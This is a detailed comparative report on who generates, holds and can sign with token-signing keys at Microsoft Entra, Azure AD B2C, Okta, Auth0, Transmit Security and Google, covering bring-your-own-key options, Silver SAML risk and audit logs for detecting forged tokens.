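Companies often want to change what a token contains. For example, an application may need a username without the part after the @ sign, or an employee number under a particular name. Microsoft's *Customize claims issued in the JSON web token (JWT) for enterprise applications* explains that this is risky because applications rely on claims that nobody can tamper with, and a malicious administrator could misuse the ability to change them. If an application identifies users by employee number, an administrator who could put any employee's number in a token could sign in as that employee.

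Microsoft requires the application to acknowledge that it accepts modified tokens, and Entra returns an error if it has not. One way to do this is to give the application its own signing key, since Microsoft usually does not allow what it calls the "Azure global sign-in key" to sign customized tokens. A single-tenant application can change a setting instead. Microsoft warns against that setting for multi-tenant applications because an outsider could then create rules that alter their tokens. The separate key is meant to mark modified tokens and has little to do with custody.

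To set one up, the customer generates a key pair and a certificate, then exports the private key to a password-protected PKCS#12 file, a standard format for moving keys between computers. An administrator uploads the file's contents, its password and the public key to the application's entry in Entra. Entra accepts no other format for the private key, so the customer has to export it from wherever it was generated.

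Microsoft's sample script for the whole process leaves stray copies of the key because it never deletes the ones it makes. It creates the key in the administrator's personal certificate store, writes a copy to a temporary folder, and then prints the uploaded data on the screen, including the private key and the password that protects it. An administrator who runs it on an ordinary laptop, as many presumably do, leaves the key in two places on the disk and perhaps in a saved terminal log.

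The new key is not on the tenant's ordinary list, so the application must also add its own identifier to the address from which it downloads keys. Microsoft then returns a list for that application. Microsoft Tech Community's *ID token issued by AAD doesn't match public signing key* describes one developer's search for a key that was missing from the ordinary list for this reason.

If the separate list contains only the application's own key, and the application trusts nothing else, a stolen platform key will not give anyone access to the application. But administrators set the application's key through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface for managing a tenant, and Graph accepts tokens signed with Microsoft's keys. The protection therefore still depends indirectly on Microsoft's keys.

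The customer can replace its key in Entra at any time, and the old one should stop working once the application refreshes its list of keys. Until then, anyone with a copy of the old key can sign tokens outside Entra, without the limits Entra places on administrators. Microsoft's *Claims customization using a policy* describes those limits. In SAML tokens, a custom key lets the customer set the username and role, which Entra otherwise restricts, and override the audience. In JSON Web Tokens, no policy can change the issuer, subject, audience, sign-in methods or well over a hundred other fields.

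### Azure AD B2C

B2C gives customers more control over the life of a signing key than Entra does, but Microsoft no longer sells it to new customers. A company might use B2C to sign shoppers in to its website with an email address or a Facebook account. A company can configure the keys only if it writes its own sign-in sequences, called custom policies, instead of using Microsoft's predefined ones.

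Microsoft keeps the keys in containers called keysets. An administrator can have Azure AD B2C generate a key pair or can upload a certificate with its private key. Microsoft describes the private keys as known only to B2C, but that can't be true of an uploaded key, because the customer had it first.

The administrator can set when a key becomes active and when it expires, and can disable it at any time. Only one key in a keyset signs at a time, and B2C switches to a newer key when that key's activation date arrives. Applications download a list of verification keys that reflects the keyset, so the customer also has some control over which keys those applications accept. Microsoft still tells developers to expect key replacements, including immediate ones in an emergency, as it does for platform keys.

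If the current key expires and the keyset has no valid successor, B2C cannot sign tokens and users cannot sign in, so Microsoft suggests keeping a spare key with no dates set. A customer that wants an expired key to stay published, so that applications can still check older tokens, has to ask Microsoft support. When a customer deletes a keyset, B2C keeps a copy with ".bak" added to the name, so the deletion doesn't prove to an auditor that a key was destroyed. A customer also cannot remove a single key from a keyset. It has to add a newer key, or create a new keyset and change the policy to use it.

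Microsoft stopped selling Azure AD B2C to new customers on May 1, 2025. According to Microsoft's FAQ, *Azure AD B2C*, existing customers can keep using the product and create new tenants, and support will last until at least May 2030. The more expensive P2 tier, which included detection of risky sign-ins, ended in March 2026.

It is unclear whether customers can keep using their uploaded signing keys after moving to Microsoft Entra External ID, the successor to Azure AD B2C. Entra Diff's *Analyze Azure AD B2C custom policies for Microsoft Entra External ID migration* (2026), a repost of Microsoft's documentation, describes a tool that scans a company's custom policies and sorts each feature by whether External ID supports it. One of the tool's categories is "Token & Claims", but the description does not mention signing keys. Microsoft calls the tool's output a best-effort assessment and tells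 customers to check it by hand. A company that depends on its own key should get an answer from Microsoft before it plans a migration.

### What Microsoft's own services accept

None of these keys would give access to Dana's mailbox or her company's files in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. B2C cannot sign anyone in to Microsoft 365. Microsoft does not state in one place that its own services reject customers' keys, but several parts of its documentation support that conclusion.

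Azure Storage is the simplest case. When a program requests a file without identifying itself, the service refuses and, in Microsoft's example, directs the program to Microsoft's own login server. In Microsoft's description of the related queue service, Entra then authenticates the user or program and returns a token that authorizes the request. The customer cannot choose a different signer at any step.

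Microsoft warns that a token issued for a customer's own API will fail signature validation at Microsoft Graph. This does not prove that customers cannot supply the signing key for Graph tokens. The token is for the wrong audience, and Graph's tokens also have a proprietary format, so it would fail even if Microsoft's platform key had signed it.

Microsoft's rules on who controls a token provide better evidence. Only the resource that a token is for can change the token's details. Dana's company runs its payroll application, so it can give that application a signing key, but Microsoft runs Graph and Azure Storage. Custom signing keys are also the only extension to standard token signing that Microsoft lists, and they belong to individual applications. Microsoft says its general guidance on access tokens does not cover tokens for its own APIs, so customers have no published rules for checking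 those tokens.

A customer's key can therefore sign tokens for software the customer wrote itself and, through SAML, for other vendors' products, such as Salesforce. It cannot sign tokens for Exchange Online, Graph or Azure Storage, where many companies keep their most sensitive material.

Customers can influence who gets a Microsoft-signed token. They can federate a domain, have Entra trust tokens from an outside issuer such as GitHub (an option in Entra Diff's *Microsoft identity platform OIDC extensibility reference*, 2026), or add an external authentication method, which Microsoft now offers to all customers. Microsoft's key still signs the token that its services check.

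Azure Storage can also authorize requests without Entra tokens. Microsoft's *Authorize requests to Azure Storage* describes several alternatives, including Shared Key, a secret that belongs to the storage account. Microsoft recommends Entra as safer and easier to use. A company that chose Shared Key to avoid depending on Microsoft's signing keys would gain little, because the service would still accept Entra tokens and the company would have another secret to protect.

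### Silver SAML: the case against importing

The main objection to supplying a key is that someone may steal the customer's copy. Semperis (2024) coined the term Silver SAML for forging SAML tokens with a stolen copy of a key that a customer had imported into a service such as Entra. The name refers to Golden SAML, in which intruders steal the signing key from a customer's own identity server, as they did in the SolarWinds attacks of 2020. After those attacks, US officials encouraged organizations to move SAML sign-in to a cloud service such as Entra, where the key would be harder to steal. Woodruff and his colleague Tomer Nahum noticed that a company that followed this advice could still be exposed if it generated the certificate itself and handled the key as it had before.

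According to Petri, many companies generate certificates with their own internal system or get them from an outside authority, then share the files by email, Slack or Microsoft Teams. Each message leaves another copy of the private key, and Entra has no record of these copies. Storing the certificate in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for keys and other secrets, protects only the copy in the vault.

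Nahum and Woodruff tested the idea with Okta as the application. Using a copy of the signing key, they signed in as a super administrator without that person's password or second factor. The forged tokens work only at applications that trust the stolen key, so the damage depends on how many applications share it. Petri's claim that a thief could reach every application in the organization that uses single sign-on is therefore too broad.

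Semperis advises customers to use only certificates that Entra generates. It also recommends limiting who owns applications in Entra, since owners can change the signing certificate. Its third recommendation is to watch for changes to signing keys, especially when the old key was not close to expiring, because an unexpected change may mean that an intruder has installed their own key. Woodruff says that having applications sign their SAML requests can also help.

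Some of this advice is easy for customers to follow. Petri notes that Entra logs changes to signing keys and that Entra's own certificates have a standard Microsoft name, so an administrator can quickly find imported ones. But Woodruff admits that Entra's audit records lack some of the detail Semperis would need to detect risky certificates precisely. Semperis has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells products that look for these certificates, though its main recommendation is free.

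Semperis rated the risk as moderate, and possibly severe if the application is critical to the business. According to a Hacker News article republished by Vulners, Semperis told Microsoft about the technique on January 2, 2024, and Microsoft replied that it did not meet the bar for immediate servicing. The article also reported that there was no evidence anyone had used it in a real attack. Microsoft's answer is reasonable in a narrow sense, because Entra was working as designed and no patch could retrieve a private key that had already been emailed. Microsoft could still warn customers more clearly, or write a sample script that doesn't print the key.

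Those who favor importing can reply that the fault Semperis found lies in how people handle keys, and that careful people can avoid it. Woodruff largely agrees about the cause, saying that identity providers are doing nothing wrong and that the problem is one of business behavior. If a company generates its key in an HSM, moves it once in encrypted form and never makes another copy, a Silver SAML attacker has nothing to steal. Companies do move keys this way, and Entrust's *Bring Your Own Key for Microsoft Azure Key Vault* (2025) gives instructions for keys from its nShield HSMs.

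Entrust's procedure works for Key Vault, but it doesn't supply keys for Entra's token signing, which is a different service. For customized claims, Entra requires a PKCS#12 file and its password, and Petri describes the same kind of file for SAML. A company can generate the key in hardware, but at some point the key has to exist as a file that ordinary software can open. The company can handle that file briefly on an offline computer, with two people present, and then destroy it. This greatly reduces the risk, although the company still has to trust that nobody copied the file first.

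It also leaves the company roughly where it would have been with a certificate from Entra, since Microsoft again has the only usable copy of the key. The company knows how the key was generated, which may satisfy an internal policy, but it can no longer sign anything itself. If it keeps a copy instead, it could move to another identity provider without changing the certificate at every application, which may be useful to a company with hundreds of them. But a Silver SAML attack depends on obtaining that copy, so it would need the same protection as the signing key of a self-hosted identity server. For most companies, Semperis's advice to use certificates that Entra generates seems right, because each SAML application gets a separate key and the company holds no copy that an attacker could steal.

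## Okta, Auth0 and Transmit Security: what bring-your-own-key covers

"Bring your own key" means something different at each of these three companies. Okta customers can add public keys that identify their applications or encrypt tokens for those applications. Auth0, a sign-in platform for software developers that Okta owns, lets customers import the key at the top of its encryption system. Transmit Security lets customers replace the key that signs an application's tokens, but they have to upload the new key. Auth0 also has a feature for customers who run their own signing system, which is the only option here that lets a customer sign users' tokens with a key the vendor has never had.

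### Keys an Okta customer can add

If Dana's company used Okta, her payroll application would have to prove its identity to Okta before collecting her token. It could use either a shared secret, like a password, or a key pair. With a key pair, the company gives Okta the public key, the application signs a short statement about itself with the private key, and Okta checks the signature. Okta's *Manage keys* recommends key pairs as substantially more secure, because only the application has the private key.

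Okta accepts up to 50 of these public keys per application. It can also fetch them from a web address the customer controls, so the customer can replace a key without changing anything in Okta. Okta's console can also generate a key pair, but Okta says to use this option only for testing.

Okta describes this as a way to "bring your own signing or encryption keys", which a buyer could easily misread. The application's key signs statements about the application. Someone who stole it could pose as the payroll application but could not use it to forge a token that names Dana, because Okta signs those tokens with a different key.

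Okta can encrypt a token with the company's public key so that only the intended application can read it. This feature is still in Early Access, a stage before general release. Encryption keeps the contents of tokens private but does little against forgery, because a forger with Okta's signing key could sign a false token and then encrypt it with the same public key, which nobody has to keep secret.

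Okta also sometimes has to identify itself to a customer's service, for example when it calls the customer's own code during a sign-in. According to Okta's help page *Manage keys*, Okta generates the key pair for this, and the customer copies the public key.

### Keys that sign Okta's tokens

Okta issues tokens through authorization servers. Every customer has a built-in one, the org authorization server ("org" is Okta's word for a tenant). Customers with the API Access Management feature can also use custom authorization servers, for example to protect their own APIs.

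Customers have the least control over the org server. According to Okta's *Key rotation*, they cannot replace its signing keys manually, and Okta does not publish the verification keys for its access tokens. Those tokens are meant for Okta's own services. A developer in the forum thread *JWT token always has invalid signature* wanted to validate one in an application and found in Okta's documentation that only Okta can. An application can ask Okta whether such a token is valid. That would expose a forgery if Okta compares the token with its own records, but not if it only checks the signature.

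With a custom server, Okta still generates the keys, but the customer can decide when to change them. When an administrator rotates the keys, the server immediately starts signing with the next key, which Okta always has ready, and marks the old one as expired. The administrator can also turn off automatic rotation, although Okta's *Rotate signing keys* advises this only for customers who cannot use it. The Storm-0558 case, in which Microsoft neglected a signing key, supports that advice.

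Okta currently rotates its keys about four times a year, while Microsoft does so every 30 days. Okta normally generates a new key a few weeks before using it but does not notify anyone, so it suggests that customers monitor the published list of keys. Customers who do so might also notice a key that appears off schedule.

Some applications cannot download keys. An administrator can have Okta generate a key for such an application and pin the application to it. The server's rotation schedule does not apply to the pinned key, so someone has to replace it manually.

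### An Okta certificate from the customer's own authority

Many companies want their certificates signed by a particular certificate authority, an internal system or outside firm that confirms who owns a key. Okta supports this for SAML and describes the procedure as a way for customers to upload their SAML certificates. Unlike with the import Entra offers, Okta generates the private key.

An administrator asks Okta for a certificate signing request, a file that contains a public key and the company's details. Okta generates a new key pair and returns only the request, according to its programming reference, so the company never handles the private key. The company's certificate authority signs the request, and the administrator sends the certificate back to Okta.

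The authority's signature therefore doesn't let the company sign tokens or stop Okta from signing them. It also doesn't help if the key is stolen, because SAML applications generally don't check with the authority.

Even so, this seems better than Entra's import for a company whose policy requires certificates from its own certificate authority. The company gets a certificate that satisfies the policy and holds no copy of the private key that a Silver SAML attacker could steal.

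As with Entra, someone has to change the certificate at both ends, and Okta says the upload to the application can't be automated. Okta lets customers copy one certificate to several applications, but recommends against it and keeps the option only for older set-ups. Okta's *Manage signing certificates* also recommends a certificate for a single application over one for the whole org.

### Where Okta stores its private keys

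*SAML Certificate Security* (Rogers, 2020), published shortly after the SolarWinds attacks, describes how Okta stores its customers' signing certificates. Marc Rogers was then a senior director of cybersecurity at Okta. Okta generates an encryption key for each new customer and uses it to encrypt the customer's data, including its SAML signing certificate. Okta then encrypts that key with a master key, which it keeps in Amazon's key service and in an HSM. Rogers wrote that, as a result, no system or employee has access to the private keys.

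That can't be literally true, because some system has to use a private key to sign tokens. According to a security white paper from Okta (2022), each tenant's keys are in a separate keystore, which a master key for that tenant unlocks. The paper says Okta caches tenant keys in memory for a short time and never stores them on disk, which presumably means never unencrypted. The HSM therefore protects the master key, but the signing key is apparently held for a time in an ordinary server's memory. NSA and CISA warned buyers about this use of the HSM label. Okta's statement does not mention the encrypted memory that Microsoft now uses for signing.

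Okta encrypts each tenant's master key in three ways, so that one failure does not lock everybody out. Two use separate key services, and Okta records all access to these services in a log that it says nobody can change or delete. The third uses a backup key in a secured location. Two employees must act together to get to it, and Okta would use it only if all the key services failed.

Okta doesn't share signing keys between customers. It describes them in the white paper as exclusive to each tenant, and a reply in the forum thread *SAML X509 public certificate* warns a developer not to trust a single certificate for all Okta customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended this kind of separation, and Entra's platform keys still lack it. This separation would not stop an intruder who controlled Okta's signing software from forging tokens for each tenant in turn.

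Okta also wrote in the white paper that customers could import their own keys to sign SAML assertions and OAuth tokens, but this conflicts with the rest of the evidence. Okta's programming reference lists no operation for uploading an application's private signing key. An administrator can have Okta generate a key, add a certificate for a key that Okta generated, or copy a key from one application to another. Okta may have been referring to the certificate procedure, or to an option it has since dropped. A buyer who needs to import a key should ask Okta to demonstrate the import.

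Okta's *Information Security Documentation* (2024), which describes the security controls for both Okta and Auth0, makes a vaguer commitment. It promises "strong encryption" for customer data but does not mention signing keys or HSMs. Customers can request an outside auditor's annual report, which is probably the best evidence about the keys that most of them will get.

Customers can also look for forgeries themselves. Rogers suggested comparing Okta's log with each application's sign-in log. A sign-in that appears only in the application's log may have come from a forged token.

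In 2023 intruders got into Okta's customer support system, but signing keys do not seem to have been involved. Kiteworks' *How the Okta Customer Support Hack Exposed Sensitive Data and Access Credentials*, a security vendor's blog post, refers to session cookies and API keys in support files. A session cookie keeps a user signed in, so a stolen one works equally well whoever holds the signing keys. Okta (2026) reports in a review of its security program that it now ends an administrator's session if the session moves to a different network operator.

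### Auth0's root key

Auth0 also has a separate signing key for each tenant. Auth0's *Signing Keys* explains that this key signs ID tokens, access tokens and SAML assertions. Customers can replace the key at any time, and tokens signed with the old key keep working until the customer revokes it. Customers cannot view or export the private key, according to Auth0's *Accessing a Tenant's Private Key*. They can supply a key pair for signing the requests that Auth0 sends to other identity providers, but these requests only ask for a sign-in and do not grant access.

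Auth0's Bring Your Own Key feature applies to the encryption of a tenant's stored secrets and data. Auth0's *Customer Managed Keys* describes four layers, each encrypting the one below.

| Key | What it encrypts | Where Auth0 keeps it | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment root key | Tenant master keys | HSM | Replace it with an imported key |
| Tenant master key | Namespace keys | Auth0's key management database | Have Auth0 generate a new one |
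| Namespace keys, for different purposes | Data encryption keys | Auth0's key management database | Have Auth0 generate new ones |
| Data encryption keys | Stored data | Next to the data | Nothing directly |

By default, all tenants in an Auth0 environment share the root key. The signing key is presumably among the secrets at the bottom of the key hierarchy. If so, Auth0 has to work down through the layers to decrypt it before signing Dana's token, unless it already has a decrypted copy in memory.

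To import a root key, an administrator downloads a public key from Auth0, uses it to encrypt a key generated by the customer, and uploads the result. Auth0's *Configure Customer Managed Keys with the Dashboard* specifies a 256-bit symmetric key for tenants on Amazon's cloud and a 2048-bit RSA private key for those on Azure. Auth0's walk-through for developers shows how to generate the key with ordinary software but recommends an HSM for real use. Unlike Microsoft's sample script for Entra, the walk-through's script deletes the unencrypted key files at the end. Customers need an Enterprise plan and the Highly Regulated Identity add-on.

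After the import, Auth0 creates a new master key for the tenant under the imported root key. The tenant no longer shares a root key with other customers. The customer knows how its root key was generated and becomes responsible for replacing it.

A customer-supplied root key doesn't change who can sign tokens. Auth0 still has the signing key and can decrypt it whenever somebody signs in. An intruder who took over Auth0's signing software could use it to sign false tokens as easily as before. A signing key stolen from memory would still work, because relying parties never check the root key.

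In principle, a customer could delete the root key in an emergency. Auth0 would presumably then be unable to decrypt the signing key and would eventually have to stop signing, but the customer would also lose access to the rest of its encrypted data. Revoking the signing key would achieve the same goal much more simply.

A related option, Control Your Own Key, lets customers replace the master and namespace keys on demand. Auth0 already replaces tenant encryption keys once a year. The option does not let customers control the signing key, despite its name, and Okta accurately describes both features as covering "top-level encryption keys".

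### A customer's public key on Auth0's list

Auth0 lets a customer hold a signing key through a separate feature, *Customer Provided Public Signing Keys*. The customer keeps the private key and gives Auth0 the public key to publish.

Suppose Dana's company used this for its payroll interface. Auth0 would authenticate Dana and issue a token signed with Auth0's key. A proxy, a program between Auth0 and the payroll interface, would change the token as needed and sign it again with the company's key. The payroll interface would then download Auth0's published list, find the company's verification key there and check the new signature. Auth0 cannot produce that signature from a public key, so the company has to provide the signing system. Auth0 suggests the feature for software embedded in remote devices, where a company may want to keep using its existing keys.

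Auth0's documentation is confusing on this point because it also says that Auth0's key management system protects the signing keys that customers "generate and provide", and its support article mentions an Early Access option for uploading a custom signing key. Both statements probably refer to this feature, but its instructions tell customers to upload only public keys. Auth0 has to prevent anyone from replacing these keys, but it doesn't have to keep them secret.

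Holding the private key protects the company only if its applications reject tokens signed with Auth0's own keys. Auth0 publishes up to ten customer keys in the same list as its own. If the payroll interface accepts any key on the list, someone who steals Auth0's key can bypass the proxy and present a forged token.

If the proxy signs any token that has a valid Auth0 signature, the thief can send it a forged token and get back one signed with the company's key. To prevent this, the proxy needs evidence that does not come from Auth0, such as proof that Dana has just used a hardware key registered with her company. A single call to Auth0's management interface replaces the whole set of customer keys, so an intruder with permission to make that call could also publish their own key without needing either of the existing private keys.

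Auth0's APIs reject tokens signed with a customer's key, much as Microsoft's services appear to. Bring-your-own-key signing is in Early Access and available only to Enterprise customers who use Auth0's Private Cloud with a custom domain.

### The key that "never leaves your control"

Transmit Security's platform, Mosaic, signs nearly all of a tenant's tokens with one key by default. Transmit Security's *Manage token signing keys* calls this the Global signing key, although it belongs to a single tenant. A customer can instead give an application a separate key, which either Transmit Security or the customer generates.

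Transmit must have a usable copy of any private key the customer brings, despite its claim that the key "never leaves your control". An administrator opens the application's settings, chooses "Upload your own key", names the key and uploads it. Once the administrator sets the key's status to "Signing", Mosaic uses it to sign every new token for that application. Signing requires the private key, and no step connects Mosaic to an HSM or signing service that the customer runs. This is therefore an imported key and, as with Entra's, somebody could steal the customer's copy.

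The claim is easier to defend if "control" means deciding when Mosaic uses the key. Each application can have up to four keys, and Mosaic never replaces an application's own keys automatically. The customer chooses which key signs new tokens, which keys Mosaic publishes only for checking older tokens, and which to disable. Disabling a key removes it from the published list immediately, but not from applications that have stored it. Okta's customers have no comparable control over the org authorization server.

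But customers get the same power over a separate key that Transmit generates. If they upload their own key instead, the only differences are that they know how it was made and, if they keep a copy, can sign tokens outside Mosaic. Transmit recommends uploading for customers whose regulators require them to generate and store the private key. An upload may satisfy such a rule, but not one that requires the customer to be the key's only holder.

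To isolate an application, a customer also has to disable the Global key once users' existing tokens expire. The basic set-up steps only set the key to "Validating", so that those tokens keep working. While it has that status, the key stays on the application's published list, and a forged token signed with it should still pass. Transmit explains the disabling step in its instructions for rotating keys.

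Mosaic's application keys support only one signature algorithm, RS256. Transmit tells customers to use the Global key if they need a different one, PS256, for example to comply with FAPI, a strict security standard developed for financial services. The customers with the strongest regulatory reasons to bring a key, including some banks, may therefore have to use Transmit's.

None of the three products shares token-signing keys between customers, according to the vendors.

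| Product and key | Who generates the private or secret key | Who can sign users' tokens with it | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta: org authorization server | Okta | Okta | Cannot rotate the server's keys |
| Okta: custom authorization server | Okta | Okta | Can rotate the keys |
| Okta: SAML certificate | Okta, even if the customer's authority signs the certificate | Okta | Can replace it, in Okta and at the application |
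| Okta: key that identifies an application | Customer, except in testing | Nobody; it signs the application's own statements | Can add, replace and remove it |
| Okta: token encryption key | Customer, except in testing | Nobody; it decrypts tokens | Can add, replace and remove it |
| Auth0: tenant signing key | Auth0 | Auth0 | Can rotate and revoke it |
| Auth0: imported root key | Customer | Nobody; it encrypts other keys | Can replace it |
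| Auth0: customer-provided public signing key | Customer | Customer | Can publish or remove the public key |
| Transmit: Global key | Transmit | Transmit | Can disable it for an application that has its own key |
| Transmit: generated application key | Transmit | Transmit | Can replace and disable it |
| Transmit: uploaded application key | Customer | Transmit, and the customer if it keeps a copy | Can replace and disable it |

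## Google: account sign-in, service accounts and Kubernetes clusters

At Google, who holds the signing keys depends on what is signing in. For people with company Google accounts, Google generates and holds all the signing keys. A program that uses Google's cloud can prove its identity with a private key that only the customer has. Customers who run programs on Google's hosted version of Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing software across many machines, can have Google sign those programs' tokens with a customer-managed key. Microsoft, Okta, Auth0 and Transmit Security document no way to sign their tokens with a customer-managed key.

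### One set of keys for every Google account

Companies give staff Google accounts through Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, or Cloud Identity, which provides accounts without Gmail. If Dana's company used either, and her payroll application used OpenID Connect, the application would receive an ID token stating who she is. Google Cloud's *Token types* explains that Google signs users' ID tokens with one worldwide set of keys, which it also uses to sign tokens for personal accounts and programs. Dana's company therefore cannot supply or replace these keys.

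Microsoft has separate keys for personal and business accounts, and Storm-0558 got into business mail because Exchange Online didn't enforce the separation. Google's ID tokens have no such separation. They all have the same issuer, and an application recognizes a company account by the "hd" claim, which contains the company's main domain. This is simpler, but a stolen key would expose more accounts, because the thief could put any company's domain in that claim. Separate keys for each customer, which the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended and Okta provides, would limit the damage.

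Applications can also let in an outsider without a stolen key. A Google Cloud customer can have Google issue an ID token for one of its own programs, with any audience it chooses. An outsider could therefore get a Google-signed token with the payroll application's identifier as its audience. If the application checked only the signature, issuer, audience and expiry, it would accept the token. It should also check the subject against its own list of users or require the right "hd" claim, which programs' tokens never contain. Google includes that claim only if the application requests it at the start of sign-in.

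A forged ID token would not open Dana's mailbox, because Google's APIs do not accept ID tokens. They generally require access tokens, most of which are in a proprietary format.

| Token | Google key that signs it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| ID token for a person or program | Worldwide set | 1 hour |
| Token from Identity-Aware Proxy, which guards customers' web applications | A separate worldwide set | 10 minutes |
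| SAML token | Specific to one Workspace or Cloud Identity account | 10 minutes |
| ID token for an AI agent with its own Google identity | Specific to one pool of agents | 1 hour |

Google can tie an AI agent's token to the agent's own certificate, so that someone who steals only the token cannot use it. This probably does little against a stolen signing key, because the thief could forge a token tied to their own certificate, unless the relying party also checks who issued the certificate.

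### SAML certificates

For SAML applications, the company's key is separate from other companies' keys, but Google still generates it. An administrator can create, assign and delete certificates in Google's Admin console, but *Maintain SAML certificates* describes no way to upload one. Administrators had less control before August 2017, when Google (2017) announced that they could change certificates without help from its support staff.

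Google lets a company have at most two certificates at a time, and by default all the company's SAML applications use the same one, whereas Entra gives each application its own by default. Someone who stole Google's key for Dana's company could enter every application that trusts it, and the company could at best split its applications between two certificates. The certificates last five years, about as long as Microsoft had planned to use the key that Storm-0558 stole.

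The company can replace a certificate sooner, but it must also update each application, as with Entra and Okta. Google warns that a new certificate may take up to 24 hours to become available. A company that suspects a theft might have to choose between locking out its staff and leaving the stolen key in use for up to a day. It should be able to avoid this by creating the second certificate in advance. Google logs the creation and deletion of certificates, so the company can also watch for changes it didn't make.

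### Programs with keys that Google has never had

Google Cloud calls a program's identity a service account. Google generates a key pair for each service account and uses it to sign on the program's behalf, and the customer never gets the private key. The customer can add up to ten key pairs of its own. Google can generate a pair, give the customer the private key and keep only the public key. The customer can also generate the pair and upload the public key. Google Cloud promises that "Google never sees the private key" in this case, so the customer doesn't need to trust Google to have discarded its copy.

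*Using a CryptoAPI-backed key as service account key* (2021) describes how customers can generate their own service account key on Windows. The private key stays on the machine that will use it, and only a certificate with the public key goes to the colleague who has permission to upload it. The certificate isn't secret, but nobody must be able to swap it in transit. This procedure creates no stray copies of the private key, like those the Silver SAML attack on Entra depends on finding. Google Cloud's sample command, however, writes the private key to an unencrypted file that the customer then has to protect.

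The customer's program can use the key in two ways. It can sign a short statement about itself and send it to Google's token server, which returns an access token. An Okta application proves its identity in a similar way before it collects a token. The program can also sign a token that some Google services accept directly. According to Google's *Self-signed JWT*, Google introduced this method in 2014 and many of its cloud APIs now accept it.

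In this second case, Google's own services accept a token signed with a key Google has never had. Neither Auth0 nor Microsoft documents anything similar. But the service account is both the issuer and the subject of the token, so the token cannot identify Dana, and it lasts an hour at most.

A program with a customer-held key can still reach Dana's data through the token server if an administrator has given its service account domain-wide delegation, which lets the account act for the company's users. The program puts Dana's email address in its signed statement, and Google returns an access token for her without asking for her password or second factor. Anyone who stole the key could do the same, within the permissions the administrator had granted. Nobody can revoke such a token during its one-hour life, although users' ordinary access tokens can be revoked.

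Google still issues the access tokens that come from the token server. Access tokens for service accounts last an hour by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer's policy allows it, and nobody can revoke them early. Google also signs service accounts' ID tokens with its worldwide keys, even if the customer has uploaded a key.

Google keeps its own key pair for a service account even after the customer uploads a key, so it can still sign as that account. An intruder who took over Google's signing service could use that pair without the customer's key. Someone with permission to upload keys could also add their own. Customers can check for added keys with Google Cloud's *List and get service account keys*, which distinguishes Google's own keys from those that customers manage. It can also show that a key has leaked. In Google's sample output, one disabled key has the status "exposed" and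 a link to the public GitHub repository where it appeared.

Google discourages customers from managing these keys, which never expire by default. It calls them "extremely powerful credentials", prefers short-lived credentials that its own services supply, and recommends blocking key uploads in most projects. The main danger is that somebody will copy the key file, so this is good advice for a company that would otherwise keep the file on a laptop, but less convincing for one that generates the key in its own HSM.

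### A cluster token signed with the customer's key

A Kubernetes cluster is a group of machines that together run an organization's programs. Its control plane decides what runs where and receives requests through a component called the API server. In Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's hosted version, Google runs the control plane on machines in its own projects. Kubernetes service accounts are identities inside one cluster and are separate from Google Cloud service accounts.

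By default, Google manages the keys that sign tokens for a cluster's service accounts. An optional set of features, GKE control plane authority, lets customers use their own keys in Cloud KMS, Google's key management service. Google intends it mainly for organizations with strict rules, such as banks, hospitals and governments.

Suppose Dana's company runs its payroll program in such a cluster. Kubernetes runs the program in a Pod, its basic unit of running software, and the Pod needs a token. The API server writes the claims, which include the service account, the Pod's name and identifier, an expiry time and a unique ID for the token. GKE computes the fingerprint of the header and claims and sends it to Cloud KMS for signing. Cloud KMS allows this because the company has given permission to use the key to GKE's service agent, the identity GKE uses for such tasks. Once Cloud KMS returns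 the signature, the API server assembles the token, and Kubernetes places it in the Pod.

Cloud KMS receives only the fingerprint, so it can't determine which service account the token identifies. It checks that the service agent has permission to use the key, then signs the fingerprint.

When the payroll program later makes a request, the API server checks the token's signature against the cluster's verification keys. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the server also checks that the Pod still exists. If it doesn't, the server rejects the token, even if the token has not expired. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen token but helps less against a stolen signing key, because the thief can forge a token that names a running Pod.

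Machines and administrators can also identify themselves to a cluster with certificates, so a company that controls only the token-signing key does not control every way to access the cluster. GKE control plane authority therefore also covers four certificate authorities.

| Key or authority | What it does |
|---|---|
| Service account signing key | Signs tokens for programs in the cluster |
| Service account verification keys | Check those tokens; normally the same key, but configured separately so that the customer can replace it safely |
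| Cluster certificate authority | Issues certificates to the cluster's machines and to others that request them |
| etcd peer certificate authority | Issues certificates for traffic between copies of etcd, the cluster's database |
| etcd API certificate authority | Issues certificates for traffic between etcd and the API server |
| Aggregation certificate authority | Issues certificates for traffic between the API server and add-on servers |

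Each certificate authority has its own key in Cloud KMS. According to Google Cloud's *Run your own certificate authorities and keys in GKE*, customers can choose software keys or keys in Google's HSMs. Google says software keys are sufficient for most uses, though all its sample commands use an HSM. It recommends separate projects for the keys and the cluster, so that the people who run the cluster don't also manage its keys.

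Google Cloud's *Encrypt etcd and control plane boot disks* says that customers can't add these features to an existing cluster, so a company that already uses GKE would have to create a new cluster and move its programs there. The new cluster must run version 1.31.1 or later. Control plane authority is available in every Google Cloud region, but the option to encrypt the control plane's disks with the customer's keys is available in only 14.

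Google also documents no way to sign with a key held outside its cloud. Its instructions for signing keys cover only software keys and keys in its own HSMs. For disk encryption, Google explicitly excludes keys that customers keep in an external system.

### Matching tokens to signatures

The clearest benefit of GKE control plane authority is a record of each signature. Google Cloud's *Verify identity issuance and usage* shows how to trace a suspicious request through three logs.

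| Log | What an entry records | Details that link it to the other logs |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes API log | A request made with a token | The token's ID |
| GKE identity issuance log | GKE issuing a token for a named service account | The token's ID and the fingerprint GKE sent for signing |
| Cloud KMS audit log | A signature made with a particular key | The fingerprint |

If a token for the payroll program is used to change settings the program never normally touches, an investigator can take the token's ID from the API log, find the entry that shows GKE issuing it, and use the fingerprint in that entry to find the signature in Cloud KMS. If no issuance entry exists, the token probably came from somewhere else. In 2023 Microsoft took ten days to reach that conclusion about Storm-0558's tokens.

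The company can also start from the Cloud KMS log and look for signatures with no matching issuance entry, which could mean that somebody used the key outside GKE's normal process. Google's guide does not describe this comparison, but the logs seem to contain the data for it. Google warns that Cloud KMS entries for tokens and certificates look the same, but each entry identifies the key, and Google's instructions create a different key for tokens. Certificates also have an extra log from Google's certificate service.

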